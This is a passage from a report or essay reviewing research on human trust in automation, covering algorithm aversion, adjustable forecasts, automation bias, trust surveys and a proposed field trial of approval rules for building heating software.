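Automation faults reduce trust, and how much depends on the fault's predictability as well as its size. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. This makes sense, because an operator can work around a constant error. For example, someone whose thermometer always reads two degrees too high can subtract two, but they can't correct one that is sometimes half a degree off in either direction, and may stop trusting it altogether.

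After a temporary fault, trust recovers gradually, but it may not return to its old level even when the automation works as well as before. One reason may be that a person who has switched to manual control can no longer see how well the automation would have done. This problem is worse for systems that act than for systems that advise, because an operator can ignore a forecast and still notice that it was right, but she can't see how a controller would have run a pump that she is running herself. A plausible remedy is for the AI to keep displaying, during manual control, the settings it would have chosen.

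The same feedback can turn a small difference between two people into a large one. An operator who trusts a new controller slightly more than a colleague does may switch it on, see it work and trust it more, while the colleague never switches it on and learns nothing about it. An average rate of use can hide this split, as an average override rate can for thermostats. Operators who never switch the controller on might need a supervised trial.

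People also compare the system with themselves, and often overrate their own ability. In an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens that Lee and See describe, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation based on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well. In another experiment, errors by a vehicle navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. An experienced operator may therefore override a system more than a novice does, without knowing more about its faults.

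### Letting people adjust a forecast

People may be more willing to use an imperfect system if they can change what it produces. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this idea in three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. The same researchers had earlier found that many people show what they call *algorithm aversion*, meaning they stop using a forecasting algorithm once they see it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own.

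In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, and the researchers told them that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants first had to choose between the model and their own judgement for all 20 forecasts. The researchers randomly varied what those who chose the model could do with its forecasts.

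Only 32% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, an increase of 44 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 30 to 58). When they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

The second study, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom to adjust the model's forecasts people needed before they would use it. When they could not adjust the forecasts, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. The gain was about half as large as in the laboratory, mostly because more people accepted the model without adjustment. A limit of 2 percentiles worked almost as well as one of 10, although it hardly lets anyone correct a bad forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control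 but cared much less about how much.

In the third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Even after seeing the errors, more than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust it, 30% chose to use it without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who had not. This suggests that a little control can build confidence in a system. However, the people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no feedback on how poor their own judgement might be. That could also explain why fewer of them chose to use the model unadjusted.

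### Use and accuracy

People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate overall, mainly because more of them used the model. The adjustments themselves did little to improve accuracy. In the first round of the third study, people who could change the model's forecasts freely did worse than those who had to accept them unchanged.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. In the second round of the third study, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who used their own judgement, 18.2 for those who used the model alone and 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10. People chose their own methods, so these figures can illustrate the effects but aren't a fair test of the methods. If 32% of people use an unadjustable model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is about 22.5. If 76% use an adjustable one, it falls to about 19.5. If an employer requires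 everyone to use the model alone, it is 18.2.

The argument for adjustable systems is therefore strongest where people are free to refuse them, as with thermostats and insulin pumps. An employer who can require staff to use a system gains less from making it adjustable. However, participants who had to use the model unchanged were also less satisfied with the process, and dissatisfied staff may find ways around a compulsory system.

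Letting people make small adjustments seems to be a good compromise. In the third study, people who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles made smaller errors in the second round than those who could adjust freely. The researchers assigned these options at random, so this comparison is more reliable. Operating limits usually apply to the machine, but in the office building one might apply to the caretaker, who could shift any setting by half a degree.

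Such limits are unsuitable when the person has important information that the algorithm lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve a forecast in that case. If the caretaker can see an open window beside the sensor, she needs to be able to change the setting by much more than half a degree. She also needs a stop button for emergencies, regardless of the experimental findings on small adjustments.

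The experiments have other limits. The participants were mostly students and online workers, and Dietvorst and colleagues say research with professional forecasters would be especially useful. A bad forecast cost the participant a few dollars at most and cost no one else anything. Participants also did nearly the same amount of work whether or not they could adjust the model, because in the first two studies even those who chose an unchangeable model entered their own forecasts. The studies therefore provide little evidence about approval fatigue. By contrast, Google's cooling operators had full control over every recommendation and asked to be relieved of the work.

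### Whether the result holds up

Several groups have repeated the basic experiment. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) changed the task, asking 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The model was off by about 80 bicycles on average, compared with average demand of 190. Some participants couldn't change its predictions, some could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles and some could use them freely. Once again, more people chose the model when they could adjust its predictions.

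Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether explaining the model would have the same effect. Half the conditions included graphs that showed how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, changed the prediction. The graphs described the model's actual workings rather than an approximation. They increased use only modestly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that explanations don't help. Only 180 of the participants had to choose for or against the model, so the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 20 percentage points. Explanations could also help people see which predictions to doubt, even if they don't make people use the model more. But if a company has money for only one of the two improvements, the evidence is better for letting people make small adjustments.

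*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, a working paper, also confirms that people use an algorithm more when they can change its results by a few per cent, but letting them influence its inputs had only a limited effect. For heating software, this would mean that asking the caretaker which data to include is a poor substitute for letting her change the temperature. An engineer should still ask her about the data, because she may well have useful things to say.

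*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another, equally accurate participant. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and letting them monitor and adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points. However, people were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and the final decisions were worse than under full delegation.

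The two sets of results can be reconciled. By switching to the model, Dietvorst's participants replaced their own, worse forecasts, and the accuracy they gained outweighed the harm from their adjustments. In the other experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, so switching brought no gain and only the effect of the adjustments remained. The 7-point increase may also be small partly because participants were choosing between two outside advisers rather than giving up their own judgement.

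Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on how reliable the system is, how expert the person is, and whether she can see and understand the information behind a recommendation. A chemical engineer with her own pressure gauge has a much better chance of improving on a controller than a volunteer who guesses from a list of numbers. A company that uses an approval gate has to measure both use and errors, because greater use doesn't show that there are fewer errors.

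### When overriding protects a reputation

People may also override a system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) uses a mathematical model of a worker who receives an algorithm's forecast and has some information of his own. His employer can't directly observe his skill. A skilled worker has good reason to disagree with the algorithm more often, so disagreeing makes a worker look skilled, and one who always agrees may struggle to justify his job. In the model's equilibrium, the worker sometimes overrides the algorithm even when his own information is less accurate. He does so more when the algorithm is less certain, because a wrong override then does less harm.

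The model is theoretical, and the same paper acknowledges that psychological causes may explain part of the behaviour. It cites a study of judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. That result fits the theory, but it would also fit the explanation that judges sincerely overrated their own insight. A rule that banned overrides would also lose whatever the remaining 10% of judges knew.

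The theory points to a danger in Singapore's advice to treat a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. Once reviewers know that a low rate looks bad, a tired reviewer's safest course is to reject a few harmless actions each week, which raises her override rate without improving her reviews. Testing reviewers with planted errors, and also counting their wrongful rejections, avoids much of this problem.

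### When people stop checking

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system. In an *error of omission*, she misses a problem because the system didn't report it. An approval gate mainly risks errors of commission, because a person has to approve a proposed action. A human on the loop mainly risks errors of omission, because nothing prompts her to look.

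How many automation failures people miss depends heavily on what else they have to do. Lee and See describe experiments in which participants who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures. When monitoring was their only task, they detected almost all of them. Researchers suspected that the poor results came from inexperienced volunteers or unrealistically frequent faults, so they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, and got the same results.

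Giving the supervision of an AI system to someone who already has a full day's work saves staff, but it may also cause the supervision to fail. Air-traffic controllers had a similar difficulty in a simulation where a device warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end, far fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they had been doing the job by hand.

Temporarily returning an automated task to people may help them notice when the automation later fails. In a flight simulation, participants monitored an automated engine display while steering and managing fuel. After the software handed the monitoring back to them for 10 minutes, they were substantially better at detecting later automation failures. This lends some support to regular manual shifts in an industrial plant, but 10 minutes in a simulator is too little to tell how often operators would need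 to practise or whether the benefit would last until the next shift.

Rare failures are also difficult because a person who sees a hundred correct recommendations in a row is right to relax a little. Checking takes time and seldom finds anything, so some researchers argue that incomplete monitoring can be a sensible balance between the effort of checking and the chance of a fault. Although this is a fair defence of the operator, it does little to justify a safety plan that relies on her to catch the one bad command in a thousand, particularly when that command could do serious harm.

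The findings on algorithm aversion and automation bias are compatible because they concern different moments. Aversion, or refusing to use algorithms, appears mostly when people decide whether to use a system they know to be imperfect, while automation bias, or following machines too readily, appears once they are using the system and have other things to do. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study showed how both can occur together. They were more willing to choose the algorithm when they could intervene, but then intervened least where it would have helped most. The bank and personnel staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also had trouble telling good advice from bad, and followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one.

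### What a trust survey can establish

Surveys are the cheapest way to study trust. They can show whether people would accept a system in their street or workplace, which matters to a government deciding whether to permit it. Asking the same people the same question every year can also show whether their opinions are changing.

Surveys are much less useful for predicting what people will do with a particular machine. In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine shut it off. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine because of such an alert and would reduce its power to idle instead. They were probably sincere, but they didn't know how they would act with an alarm in front of them.

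Questionnaires about a person's general attitude toward automation can mislead about how well that person will catch its failures. In one condition of an experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest one possible explanation, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. A company that chose its reviewers for their distrust of AI might therefore get worse reviewers.

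Survey questions about "AI" in general also don't measure trust in a particular device. In experiments with several automatic controllers, a fault in one reduced people's trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. People can evidently make finer distinctions than most surveys ask for. A woman might distrust AI in general because of what she has read about chatbots, but rely without hesitation on the pump that keeps her alive.

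Comparisons of trust between countries need even more care. Lee and See describe a questionnaire in which 501 Americans reported more trust in other people than 1,136 Japanese respondents did. If a survey found that Americans trusted an AI system more, the difference might have nothing to do with the system. The survey could also ask about a familiar machine, such as a lift, for comparison.

### A trial of approval rules

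In the experiments on adjustable algorithms, researchers assigned people to conditions at random, but the tasks were forecasts made on a screen. Thermostats, pumps and coding agents provide records of real use, though people mostly chose their own settings. To learn how an approval rule affects trust, use and safety, researchers would need to assign the rule at random in a system that controls real equipment.

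Suppose a company manages 240 office buildings with the same heating software and could vary two things independently. In half the buildings, the software would need the caretaker's approval before any large change. In the other half, it would act within the same limits and inform her. In each group, half the caretakers could adjust a setting by up to one degree, and the others could only accept the setting or switch to manual control. Everyone would keep a stop button. The company should assign whole buildings, not individual caretakers, to each condition, because two caretakers who share a building would see each other's screens.

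This design would let the company answer both questions with the same buildings. If 70% of caretakers were still using the software after a year with the approval rule and 85% without it, 120 buildings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company would have to count every building, including those where the caretaker stopped using it in the first week.

To judge which rule was better, the researchers would record energy consumption, complaints about cold rooms and the time caretakers spent on requests, as well as use. Every few months they would ask each caretaker to rate her trust and predict how the software would do in ten specific situations, such as a hard frost or a public holiday. They would compare her predictions with the results to see whether her trust was warranted. The approval rule might lower reported trust but teach caretakers when the software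 tends to fail, which researchers would count as a loss if they relied only on a survey.

Even 240 buildings would be too few to measure rare disasters such as burst pipes. The researchers could instead test the caretakers with planted commands in a simulator, early in the trial and again near the end, because a caretaker who reads every request in October may be approving them unread by March.
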